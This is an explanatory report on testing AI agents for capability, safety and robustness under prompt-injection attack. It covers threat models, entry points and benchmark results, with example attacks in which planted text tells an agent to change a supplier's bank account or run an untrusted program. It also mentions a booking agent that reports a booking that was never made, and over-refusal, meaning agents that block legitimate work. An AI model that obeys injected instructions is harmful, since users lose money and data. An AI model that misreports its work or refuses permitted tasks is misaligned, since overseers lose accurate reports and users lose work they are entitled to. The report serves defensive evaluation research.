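# Testing AI agents for capability, safety and robustness together under attack

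## What is measured when an agent is attacked during a task

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools and reading what they return. Developers connect agents to mailboxes, company databases, web browsers and payment systems, where a mistake or a manipulation can alter records, move money or disclose private data. To test an agent, researchers give it an ordinary job and place something hostile or faulty among the materials it works with. They record whether it finished the job, whether it did harm, and how much worse it performed than it does without interference.

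### An agent at work

Suppose a purchasing clerk asks an agent to read a supplier's new price list, sent as an email attachment, and update the supplier's record in the company database. The agent's model only produces text, so to open the attachment it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool (here, a document reader) and gives its arguments (the name of the file). Software around the model executes the call and adds the text of the price list to the model's input. The model then writes a call to look up the supplier's record, another to change the prices, and finally a message telling the clerk that the work is done.

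The software around the model is called the harness. It gives the model its instructions and tools, runs the tool calls and, in a test, records what happens. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the test. This section uses "harness" for both. The guide also notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together, so the same model may score differently with other tools or checks.

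A trace is the full log of a run, including every tool call with its arguments and result. Testers need both the trace and the final state of the environment, because an agent's closing message is poor evidence of what it did or what changed. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports a successful booking when the database holds no reservation. For the price list, a tester would compare the supplier's record with what it should contain, and would read the trace for actions that don't appear in the record, such as opening a confidential file.

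### Capability, safety and robustness

Capability is whether the agent finishes the task the user set. Safety is whether it avoids causing harm while working on it. Robustness is how little either changes when a tester alters what the agent sees.

If an agent completes a share *C* of its tasks under clean conditions and a share *P* under perturbation, its capability has fallen by *C* − *P*, or by (*C* − *P*)/*C* as a proportion of its clean score. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten models, reports the proportion. With plain subtraction, a model that completes few tasks even under clean conditions looks robust because its score cannot fall far.

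Safety can also be measured with and without an attack. When an attack aims at one particular action, such as replacing the supplier's bank account number, the rate of that action without the attack should be close to zero, since an agent working from an unaltered price list has no reason to touch the account number. Testers therefore usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, without a matching figure for runs that weren't attacked.

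Agents can do harm even when nobody attacks them, so the baseline for harm is not zero. *BARC-Bench* (2026) has no attacker. It gives agents benign requests, but fulfilling them can cross a safety boundary that the agents were not warned about. The benchmark classifies each run as safe completion, unsafe or deferral, which means that the agent stopped and asked the user before doing anything harmful. A simple pass or fail cannot distinguish an agent that defers, leaving the job unfinished, from one that overwrites the wrong record.

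Authors define "safety" and "security" differently. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use "safety" for matters of unintended harm and "security" for matters of deliberate attack. By their definitions, a successful attack on the clerk's agent is a security breach that leads to a safety failure. They note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 uses "safety" more broadly, to include malicious use.

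*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework now under revision, takes its definitions from international standards. It defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment, and it places confidentiality and integrity under "secure". A leaked customer list would therefore fit more naturally under security than safety. The document defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), includes adversarial interference among the circumstances a robust agent must withstand. The survey adds that robustness is often necessary for safety but never sufficient, since an agent can be reliably good at pursuing the wrong objective.

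From here on, "safety" refers to the outcome of a run. An agent that changes the bank details has acted unsafely, whether an attacker planted the instruction or the agent misread a table. "Robustness" refers to the comparison between runs, whether the perturbation is hostile or accidental. "Security" means resistance to attackers, and this report uses the term only where a source does.

### Three ways a job can go wrong

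Suppose someone inserts a passage into the price list instructing any AI system that reads it to replace the supplier's account number. The clerk did not write the passage and may never see it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model as its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Kai Greshake and colleagues, described the indirect threat early and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications built for the purpose.

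The weakness comes from how developers build agents. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), current designs generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and the task's untrusted data into a single input, so an attacker only needs to produce something that looks like ordinary data. Qi and colleagues cite a real-world case, the "EchoLeak" vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched it.

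A harmful request from the user is a different problem from injection. If the clerk asks the agent to falsify the record, the task itself is harmful and the agent should decline it. Under injection the task is still legitimate, so the agent should update the prices and ignore the planted instruction. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) builds its argument on this difference. A chatbot can prevent harm by declining to write a dangerous text, but an agent that declines to act leaves the user's task undone, when the safe course was usually to do it within limits.

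Models that score well on refusing harmful requests can score badly on resisting injected instructions, and vice versa. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on several agent-safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm, which uses harmful user requests, and a benchmark of injected instructions. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89 out of 1, but nearly the worst score for resisting injection, 0.32. Mistral-Large had the worst score on AgentHarm, 0.24, but scored 0.81 against injection. They ran each model only once per benchmark. AgentHarm also credits a model for any part of a harmful task left undone, so some of Llama's 0.89 may reflect inability rather than refusal. Even so, gaps this large are a good reason not to treat a score for refusing harmful requests as a score for resisting injected instructions.

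The remaining case is accidental faults, such as an attachment that is last year's price list or a database that returns half a record. Xu and colleagues give the example of an outdated policy document that leads a customer-service agent to approve a refund that current rules forbid. The agent has to notice that something does not fit and then check or ask, because there is no suspicious command to disregard.

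Unlike a fault, an attacker also adapts. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with messages sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, catches random corruption, but someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against tampering requires a secret key. By the same reasoning, an agent's success in coping with stale files and broken tools is little evidence of how it would fare against a person looking for its weak points.

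### Why separate tests mislead

The clerk should want neither an agent that does nothing nor one that carries out every instruction it reads, whoever wrote it, but each can score well on some tests. An agent that does nothing never changes a bank account number, so it gets a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful actions. Its performance also doesn't fall under attack, because it completes no tasks even without one. Carrying out every instruction helps on clean tasks, so the second agent may rank first on a capability test.

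Real scoring rules do reward such degenerate behaviour. One of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, R-Judge, shows a model stored traces and has it label each one safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the traces labelled unsafe really are) and recall (how many of the unsafe traces the model caught). A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share π of traces that are in fact unsafe, which gives

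F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

With π = 0.527, the share of unsafe traces in R-Judge, the constant answer scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe traces to some degree, which the constant answer cannot do. R-Judge tests how models judge other agents' runs rather than how they act, but any score that gives no credit for getting harmless cases right has the same problem.

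Conversely, capability scores can fail to show that an attack succeeded. In *ToolHazard* (2026), a benchmark of 87 multi-step tasks, GPT-5 had nearly the same utility score under two ways of packaging an injection (81.1 and 80.6), but the attack succeeded in 1.2% of cases with one packaging and 51.5% with the other.

Separate averages for task success and safety do not show how often an agent achieves both in the same run. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) reports results on errands that contained a trap, such as a request that leans towards sending an email without authorising it. GPT-5.6 Sol with basic instructions reached the goal in 73% of runs and avoided a violation in 72%. Given those figures, the share of runs that did both could have been anywhere from about 45% to 72%. It was 56%, which could be found only by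 scoring both outcomes on the same runs. The researchers work for Wajo AI and were evaluating its own assistant, which is a reason for caution about how far it beats the competition, but does not affect this arithmetic.

The choice of measures also affects developers' incentives, and Anthropic's guide notes that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization." Developers will tend to tune their agents towards caution if they measure only harm, and towards compliance if they measure only completion.

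### The matched pair

The basic design that addresses these problems is a matched pair of runs, in which the agent does the same job once clean and once perturbed, with the same tools, harness and grader. The clean run tests whether the agent can do the job, and the perturbed run tests whether it still can and whether it now does something harmful. The design catches both an agent that does nothing, which fails the clean run, and one that obeys every instruction, which fails the perturbed run.

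The comparison is meaningful only if the perturbation leaves the task intact. Xu and colleagues require that each edit change only one source of information, keep the user's goal the same, and leave at least one way to succeed. If a tester deleted the new prices from the attachment and left no other way to get them, the tester would learn nothing about the agent from its failure.

Testing models both with and without perturbation reveals differences that clean scores alone don't show. On one of Xu and colleagues' two task sets, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 without perturbation. Under perturbation, Hunyuan-3-High fell to 54.1, a loss of 15.5%, and Qwen3.8-Max fell to 36.4, a loss of 43.1%.

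Xu and colleagues attribute any difference within a pair to the perturbation. This is safe for averages over many pairs but less so for a single pair, because language models vary from run to run. An agent may complete a task with no attack, then fail the identical task on the next run. One success followed by one failure could therefore be chance, so testers need many tasks, repeated runs or both before they can attribute a drop in performance to the attack.

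Another kind of pair changes what the right action is. In the Wajo evaluation, every trap has a control that differs in one detail. For instance, in the control the user might say yes when asked whether to send the email. The assistant should hold back in the trap and go ahead in the control. The control catches over-refusal, which is blocking legitimate work for the sake of safety. A clean run can miss this if nothing in it looks risky. In a clean and perturbed pair, by contrast, the right outcome for the user is the same in both runs, so the difference between the runs can be used to measure robustness.

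### From attack-only tests to joint scoring

Early benchmarks for injection concentrated on the attack. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, March 2024) combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Each case starts mid-task, on the assumption that the agent has already made the correct tool call for the user. The agent then receives a result containing the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool and, in attacks that steal data, also sends the data on. GPT-4, prompted to alternate between reasoning and acting, fell for 24% of the attacks, and for 47% when the planted instruction was reinforced.

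InjecAgent's design was a sensible way to establish that the danger was real, and it kept poor tool use from being mistaken for resistance to the attack. But it cannot show whether an agent that ignored the attacker went on to finish the user's task, or whether it could have found the right tool unaided. Zhan and colleagues did assess the relevance and clarity of the agents' responses to supplement the attack success rate.

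*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, June 2024) tests agents on whole tasks in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies, where the agents choose which tools to use. Every user task can run with or without an attack. The grader checks in the same run whether the user's goal and the attacker's goal were each met. CAISI later built its own experiments on the framework.

The first results, from models that newer ones have long since overtaken, already showed why joint scoring is useful. GPT-4o completed 69% of user tasks on clean runs, and the attacker reached the goal in 48% of attacked runs. Against Cohere's Command R+, the attacker succeeded in about 1%, the lowest figure among the ten models. Its task completion barely changed under attack, falling from 25.4% to 25.1%. Judged on safety and robustness alone, Command R+ was the best choice, but it failed about three quarters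 of user tasks even without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that its low attack success rate is partly due to weak models often failing to carry out the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injected instructions. Joint scoring is still not the norm, and 24 of the 40 benchmarks catalogued in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) measure only safety.

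## Choosing the threat and where it enters the run

Before building a matched pair, a tester has to decide what the perturbed run will contain. For an attack, the tester defines a threat model, which is security engineers' term for who the attacker is, what they can write to, what they know and what they want. In the price-list example, the attacker is an outsider who can write only the text of an attachment, may not know which model the clerk's company uses, and wants to change the bank account number in the supplier's record. The same agent might get a very different score if the attacker were an employee who could edit the company database.

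### The attacker

The attacker may be the agent's own user or a third party. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests both. It calls an outsider's attack indirect and a malicious user's attack direct, though a malicious user may also plant material elsewhere. The choice of attacker affects which agents look weakest. Indirect attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro in Google's agent software and 41.7% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the OpenClaw agent. Direct attacks succeeded 47.9% of the time against the Gemini agent and 59.6% of the time against the DeepSeek agent.

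Write access matters at least as much. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into three levels. At the interface level, attackers can use only the inputs open to them, such as a message to the agent or a product description. At the state level, they can alter the agent's stored memory or the values that its tools return. At the control level, they can rewrite the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The benchmark has 750 tasks in food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. In the in-store tasks, attacks placed in the agent's surroundings, such as in product descriptions, succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 14% of the time. Attacks on tool outputs and system prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time. An attacker who can rewrite the system prompt has already breached the system, so the higher figure doesn't indicate the risk from outsiders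 who lack that access.

Chen and colleagues restrict attackers to places that an outsider could plausibly reach. They allow an email from an outside address or a comment on a public website, but not an entry in a company's internal ticket system. In one of their cases, the user asks the agent to read recent email and answer a customer. The attacker uses an ordinary webmail account, which anyone could open, to send an email containing a made-up earlier exchange in which the user seems to have agreed to a payment.

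Knowing the names of the user and the model helps an attacker little, but getting either name wrong makes an attack much less likely to succeed. Debenedetti and colleagues varied whether the injected text addressed the user and the model by name. Against GPT-4o, an attack that named neither succeeded in 45.8% of cases, and one that named both correctly succeeded in 47.7%. A wrong user name cut the rate to 23.2% and a wrong model name to 23.7%. A tester who reuses an attack on a second model without changing the model name could therefore make that model look safer than it is. Attackers may also need to know little about the agent's workplace, since CAISI found that attacks developed for AgentDojo's simulated office also worked in its other three environments.

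The attacker's goal has to be harmful enough to matter and specific enough to check. CAISI's goals range from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average over goals this different is a poor measure of the damage an attacker could do. Chen and colleagues confirmed that their goals were seriously harmful by first giving them to agents as plain requests, which almost all the agents refused. Goals also differ in difficulty. One of AgentDojo's goals requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so the attack success rate for that goal was zero.

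### Entry points

An attack has to enter through something the agent reads, and each route tests a different kind of trust.

Attacks in the user's message test whether the agent follows its rules when the user is dishonest. In *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a customer presses an airline's service agent for compensation they are not entitled to. DTap has 1,878 tasks with a malicious user.

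Indirect injections usually enter through tool results, such as emails, web pages, files and database records. AgentDojo uses only this route. *AgentThreatBench* has six test cases in which an agent sorts an inbox and eight in which a support agent looks up customer records. It is part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software.

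A tool description, the short text explaining what a tool does and what arguments it takes, reaches the model before it calls any tool. If an outside company supplies the tool, it usually writes the description too, so an attack placed there tests whether the agent trusts its suppliers too much. Chen and colleagues found that attacks in tool descriptions succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro in 63.4% of cases, compared with 26.7% for attacks in the environment, such as emails and calendar entries. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, the figures were 31.4% and 19.7%. The researchers suggest that agents trust the environment less because they treat it as more external. That is plausible, but every attack task has its own goal, so the entry point may not explain the whole difference.

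A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts and templates, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. People share and download skills, so an attacker may be able to alter one before the user installs it. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests this route with honest users and hostile skill files. On average, attacks that relied on misleading context, such as false examples or references, succeeded 58.7% of the time, compared with 19.2% for attacks through compromised software components, such as program loaders. DTap also includes skill attacks, which succeeded 83.3% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 27.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates match 15 and 5 successes in 18 attempts, so there may be very few skill-only cases.

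Some agents store notes and consult them later, so an attack can also enter through memory. AgentThreatBench has ten memory cases, some of them clean. In the easy and medium attacks, the attacker can only add to what is stored, so the true information remains beside the false. In the hard attacks, the attacker replaces the entire contents of a field. If a test uses replacement, the right answer has to be available somewhere else for the user task to remain possible.

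When several agents work together, one agent's message becomes another's input, so an attack can pass from one agent to the next. This route has received less attention. AgentThreatBench covers two of the ten risks on a list for agents from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. Inspect Evals leaves communication between agents to possible later releases.

### AgentDojo step by step

Many later projects reuse AgentDojo or define themselves against it, so its construction is worth following in detail.

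Debenedetti and colleagues began with four environments: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each holds its data as objects that the tools can read and change. The office, for example, has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. If the agent deletes a file, the file is gone for the rest of the run. Environments that keep changes in this way are called stateful.

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks. Each has a written request, a function that checks whether the agent fulfilled it, and a reference list of tool calls that would complete it. The tasks need up to 18 calls. The attacker's goals, which AgentDojo calls injection tasks, have the same three parts and take between one and 20 steps.

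The environments contain placeholders where an attacker's text can go, such as in an email in the user's inbox or on a web page. For each user task, the software uses the reference list to find which tools the agent needs, and puts the attack only where those tools will return it. This makes it less likely that the agent finishes the task without encountering the attack. The attack is a separate piece of code that takes a goal and returns text for each placeholder, so researchers can add a new attack without rewriting the tasks.

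Within each environment, every user task is paired with every attacker's goal:

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The 629 pairings are not independent, because each user task and each attacker goal appears in many of them. If one goal is easy to achieve, it raises the score across all the tasks paired with it.

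After a run, the two checking functions examine the agent's answer and compare the environment before and after. For a question about appointments, they check the answer, while for a hotel booking, they look for the reservation. Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed rules rather than a language model to run the tools and grade the results, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model doing either job. This means someone has to write every check by hand, but running the tests is cheap. In 2024, the 629 attacked runs cost about $35 with GPT-4o, and the 97 clean runs about $4.

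In AgentDojo, attacks worked best near the end of the text a tool returned, with success rates of up to 70% against GPT-4o. A real attacker can sometimes influence this position, for instance when a tool sorts its results by date, but AgentDojo does not model this. In its Slack environment, attacks succeeded 92% of the time, possibly because the attacker controls a large share of what the tools return.

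### The US government's version

In early 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, published *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), a modified copy, or fork, of AgentDojo that runs in Inspect. Its developers fixed bugs in the tasks and removed some low-quality ones. They also added goals to the office environment that involve stealing data in bulk, and built a new terminal environment for testing whether an attacker can run programs on the user's computer. AgentDojo's maintainers have since added most of the bug fixes, and the data-theft goals, to the original.

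For the terminal tests, CAISI gave the agent a working Linux command line inside a container, an isolated space that stands in for the user's machine. The attacker's goal is to make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address. Another new goal is automated phishing, in which the agent sends a personalised email with a suspect link to everyone the user is due to meet. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and frequently followed the malicious instructions in all three new areas. A benchmark's original list of goals can leave out some of the most serious attacks.

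These changes also mean that "AgentDojo" no longer refers to one fixed test, so a quoted score should include the version. In the version of Debenedetti and colleagues' benchmark that now runs in Inspect, the office environment has 14 attacker goals, up from 6. With 40 user tasks, that makes 560 pairings of a task with a goal, instead of 240. The office's share of all pairings in the four original environments rises from 38% to 59%, so it affects an overall average much more. The Inspect version also has an extended office with terminal access, 42 user tasks and 15 attacker goals. GPT-4o completed about as many clean tasks in the Inspect version as in the original, but attacks on it succeeded 31.4% of the time instead of 47.7%. The versions differ in both their tasks and the software that runs the agent, so it is hard to say which change lowered the rate.

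### Existing tasks or new ones

A tester can write new tasks, as Debenedetti and colleagues did, or add attacks to tasks that others have written, as DoomArena does. In DoomArena, software called an attack gateway wraps an existing benchmark and inserts hostile material into what the agent sees. A short configuration file names the component the attacker controls, the attack to use and the test for success. Boisvert and colleagues wrote gateways for τ-Bench, in which agents serve airline and retail customers, and for BrowserGym, a framework for testing agents that use web browsers.

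Borrowed tasks are useful because nobody designed them to suit the attack. They also make it easy to try one attack in several settings. Hostile pop-ups succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 88.5% of tasks on a copy of Reddit but in 42.7% of tasks on a shopping site, so results from either site alone would have been a poor guide to the agent's robustness on the other.

The disadvantage is that the borrowed tasks may be a poor fit. GPT-4o completed only 21.2% of the Reddit tasks without any attack, so most of them could not show a loss of capability. Comparisons between threats also need care. Boisvert and colleagues point out that the attack success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 2.7% with a malicious customer and 39.1% with a malicious product catalogue. The change of attacker alone cannot account for this gap, because the first figure comes from airline tasks and the second from retail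 tasks with a different agent design. The attackers' goals also differ, since the customer wants unauthorised compensation and the catalogue's owner wants personal data.

SkillSafetyBench lies somewhere in between. Jin and colleagues built 155 attack cases from 47 tasks in SkillsBench, which measures whether helpful skills improve an agent's work. They changed the user's request as little as possible and put the attack in the skill's instructions, often together with supporting files such as helper scripts, stored notes or reference documents. For each case they wrote a program that checks the files and logs left by the run for evidence of one particular harm. Three experts then reviewed every case.

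The original tasks already had graders, so Jin and colleagues could also measure the loss of capability. On a subset of 60 cases, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex agent completed 50.0% of tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one. Some attacks succeeded even when the agent fully completed the user's task, and users are least likely to notice these. When the researchers removed the attacks' supporting files, attacks that depended on those files succeeded far less often, so testing only the skill's written instructions would miss part of the danger. Because they picked tasks that could plausibly carry the attacks, the results show what a hostile skill can do, but not how often ordinary work would make such attacks possible.

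Writing everything from scratch gives the most control but takes the most labor and money. To build DTap, Chen and colleagues needed about 16,000 hours of work by 17 specialists over 20 months, plus roughly $120,000 in model fees. DTap has 6,682 tasks across 14 fields, including medicine, finance and law, with attackers' goals drawn from real policies and regulations. Its main results give task completion only for the 2,806 tasks without an attack, so they do not show how much work an agent still completes under attack. AgentThreatBench scores both outcomes but has just 24 cases. Its inbox test has six, so one changed result moves the score by 17 percentage points.

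### Simulated or real tools

Benchmark builders simulate services in varying detail. Testing on live services would be the most realistic choice, but a successful attack could send real money or delete real files, and the tester could not restore the starting conditions for the next run.

DTap has copies of more than 50 environments, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Chen and colleagues matched the names, descriptions, inputs and outputs of the real services' tools, and often the screens too. Testers can reset each copy to a saved state and insert material at prepared points, such as an incoming email or a public review. After the run, a program checks what changed, for example whether a payment went through.

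Chen and colleagues criticise AgentDojo as a static benchmark with attacks embedded in hard-coded tool outputs. This is only partly fair, because AgentDojo's tools read and change shared data, and researchers can add new attacks and tasks. However, its tools are much simpler than the commercial products they imitate. Chen and colleagues expect results from their closer copies to carry over to the real services. A matching interface makes this more likely, but firm evidence would require running the same attacks on both a copy and the real service.

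A test can simulate some tools and use working versions of others. CAISI's terminal tests combine a simulated inbox with a working command line in an isolated container. This is a sensible compromise when the danger lies in running code, because the agent can actually run programs without putting anyone's computer at risk.

### Whole runs or single calls

AgentDojo, DoomArena, DTap, SkillSafetyBench and AgentThreatBench all run an agent through a task from start to finish. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, test a single model call instead. They argue that a language model keeps no memory between calls, so everything it needs for the next step is in its input. A tester can therefore reconstruct the input as it stands at the moment of attack and skip the rest of the run.

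They call such a reconstruction a threat snapshot. Let *C* be the full input at the chosen step, including the system prompt, the earlier messages and the tool definitions. The tester inserts an attack *a* to get a poisoned input *C*ₐ and passes it to the model *m*, which returns the output *m*(*C*ₐ). A scoring function then rates from 0 to 1 how closely the output matches what the attacker wanted. For the clerk's agent, *C*ₐ would include the doctored price list, and the scorer would check whether the model's next tool call changes the account number.

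The b3 benchmark from Bazinska and colleagues has ten simulated applications, each at three levels of protection. The first level has a basic system prompt. The second has a more detailed prompt and, where relevant, additional harmless data around the attack. The third keeps the basic prompt and adds a check in which the same model judges the response. Some attacks arrive through the user's message and others through documents, web pages or tool definitions. The researchers ran the same set of attacks, supplied by players of an online game, against 34 models. In the Inspect Evals implementation, *b3*, the scoring rule depends on the attacker's aim. The program checks the tool's name and arguments for a harmful tool call, and measures the overlap with the original for leaked text.

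Single calls are quick to run, and every model faces the same situation. But b3's scores measure only how well the attack achieves its aim, not how well the model does the user's task. A snapshot also assumes, as an InjecAgent case does, that the agent would have reached that point.

Attacks that need several steps are harder to handle. Bazinska and colleagues propose splitting them into a chain of snapshots, although b3 itself contains only single-step attacks. If *p*₁ is the chance that the first step succeeds, and each later *p* is the chance that its step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, the whole attack succeeds with probability

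*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

An attack with three steps that each succeed half the time succeeds only one time in eight, so a high score on one snapshot may exaggerate the danger of the full attack. The success rates of later steps are also hard to estimate, because the tester has to supply the earlier messages that the agent would have written itself in a real run.

Testing a single call also leaves out most of the harness, which can change the result considerably. In DTap, indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 35.6% in OpenClaw. In SkillSafetyBench, attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded 50.3% of the time in Codex and 33.5% in Claude Code. Bazinska and colleagues themselves note that the software around the model is crucial to a real agent's security. A developer choosing between models can learn a lot from b3, but a company deciding whether to give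 an agent access to its supplier database needs to test whole runs in the harness it intends to use.

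## Scoring the task and the attack in the same run

An attacked run gets two checks, one for the task and one for the attack. For the clerk's price list, the first covers the prices and the second covers the bank account number, and any combination of results is possible. Researchers average these results over hundreds of runs in different ways, so two papers can use the same name for different quantities.

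### AgentDojo's three measures

Debenedetti and colleagues define three measures for AgentDojo. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent solves the user task "without any adversarial side effects". The third is the usual attack success rate (ASR), which they call "targeted".

For each attacked run, let *u* be 1 if the agent completed the user task and 0 if it did not, and let *h* be 1 if it carried out the attacker's goal and 0 if it did not. Over *n* attacked runs,

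completion *U* = (sum of *u*) / *n*

ASR *S* = (sum of *h*) / *n*.

Here *U* counts every completed task, including those in runs where the attacker also succeeded. Whether *U* equals "utility under attack" depends on how one interprets the wording about side effects, a problem discussed below.

Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report the complement of utility under attack, which they call the untargeted attack success rate, because some attackers only want to stop the agent from doing its work. For GPT-4o the rate was 49.9%, but the model also failed 31% of tasks without an attack, so the attack accounts for a net loss of about 19 percentage points. Injections designed only to make the agent stop were no better at preventing it from completing its tasks than the ordinary attack, in which the attacker had a separate goal.

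A comparison of clean and attacked completion also has to give each task the same weight on both sides. Banking tasks make up 16 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks (16%) but 144 of its 629 attacked runs (23%), because each banking task is paired with more attacker's goals. If the clean score were a simple average over the 97 tasks, an agent that was unusually good at banking would look more robust than it is. Debenedetti and colleagues seem to have avoided this problem. Their clean score for Command R+, 25.44%, matches 160 out of 629 but no whole number of tasks out of 97.

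Two versions of AgentDojo also describe "security" in opposite ways. In the original, the security function checks whether the attacker's goal *has* been met, so a positive result means the attack succeeded. The documentation for the Inspect version describes "security" as whether the agent *avoided* the attacker's goal. Copying a security score from one version into a table of results from the other could make the most secure model look like the least secure.

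### Four possible outcomes

Because each run has two yes-or-no results, it can end in one of four ways. Here is an invented example of 100 attacked runs:

| | Attacker's goal not achieved | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| User task completed | 60 | 10 |
| User task not completed | 22 | 8 |

The agent completed the user task in 60 + 10 = 70 runs, so *U* is 70%. It carried out the attacker's goal in 10 + 8 = 18 runs, so the ASR is 18%. It completed the user task without carrying out the attacker's goal in 60 runs, so the safe completion rate is 60%. "Safe" here refers only to the attacker's goal, since the check on the bank account number would not catch an agent that deleted another supplier by mistake.

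*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of injection attacks on multi-robot systems, sorts its runs the same way and names each outcome. The 60 runs in the example would be "injection resisted", the 10 "both completed", the 8 "full hijack" and the 22 "denial of service".

Two of these names imply more than the checks can establish. "Denial of service" implies that the attack stopped the work, but the agent may have failed for reasons unrelated to the attack. The robot study excluded two tasks partly because the robots completed them in only 10% and 0% of runs without an attack. "Injection resisted" implies that the agent encountered the injection. In AgentDojo runs analysed in *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026), the injection appeared in the agent's trace in only 1,089 of 2,592 hostile runs. The paper therefore treats ASR after exposure as a separate rate, calculated only over the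 runs in which the agent saw the attack. If the agent in the invented example had seen the injection in only 50 of its 100 runs, its ASR after exposure would be 18 out of 50, or 36%.

The 22 runs with neither result are the most mixed group. They could include an agent that spotted the injection and stopped to warn the clerk, one that crashed, and one that tried to obey the attacker but failed. The robot study separates out the last case with an attempt rate, the fraction of the attacker's steps that the model tried to carry out, whether or not the robot completed them. Its ASR is also a fraction of steps rather than of runs, so an attack that completes half its steps counts as half a success.

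The 10 runs in which the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's are the easiest to overlook, because the user has the result they asked for. Such runs aren't rare. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, 186 of the 2,592 hostile runs passed both of AgentDojo's checks. Agents also cause harm while doing useful work when there is no attack. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, tested three agents on a shared set of realistic scenarios. When the agents completed a task, they often mishandled data, for example by opening information they didn't need or sending it to the wrong recipient. None was fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios.

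Researchers who build attacks sometimes count an attack as successful only if the agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's task in the same run. *SIR* (2026), a study of automated attacks on agents that operate a computer, uses this rule. Under it, the attack in the invented example succeeded 10% of the time instead of 18%. The lower figure would reflect the stricter definition of success and wouldn't mean that the agent was safer.

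### What completion and ASR leave open

Many papers publish *U* and *S* but not the four counts. The two averages give only upper and lower limits on how often an agent does well on both, as in the Wajo evaluation.

Let *B* be the share of runs in which the agent did both. Safe completion is then *U* − *B*. *B* can't be larger than either *U* or *S*. It also can't be smaller than *U* + *S* − 1, because if the two shares add up to more than 100%, some runs must belong to both. So safe completion lies between

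*U* − min(*U*, *S*) and min(*U*, 1 − *S*).

With *U* at 70% and *S* at 18%, the share of runs where the agent finishes the task and the attack fails can be anywhere from 52% to 70%. Out of 100 runs, an agent at the bottom of this range finishes the task in all 18 runs where the attack succeeds, leaving 52 runs with the task only and 30 with neither. An agent at the top finishes the task in none of those 18 runs, leaving 70 with the task only and 12 with neither. A company might well deploy one of these agents and reject the other, even though they have the same completion rate and ASR.

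The possible range for safe completion, where the agent finishes the task and the attack fails, is narrow when attacks rarely succeed. In the leaderboard figures quoted in the Inspect documentation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a utility under attack of 77.3% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 7.3%. If utility under attack counts every completed task, including those where the attack also succeeded, its safe completion rate was between 70.0% and 77.3%, which is precise enough for most purposes. GPT-4o had a utility under attack of 50.1% and an ASR of 47.7%, so on the same assumption its safe completion rate was between 2.4% and 50.1%.

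Boisvert and colleagues publish the missing number. In DoomArena, they define the stealth rate as the fraction of tasks in which both the agent and the attack succeed, which is *B*. All four outcomes then follow by subtraction. These are the results for agents without a defence, in the airline tests with a malicious customer and the retail tests with a malicious product catalogue:

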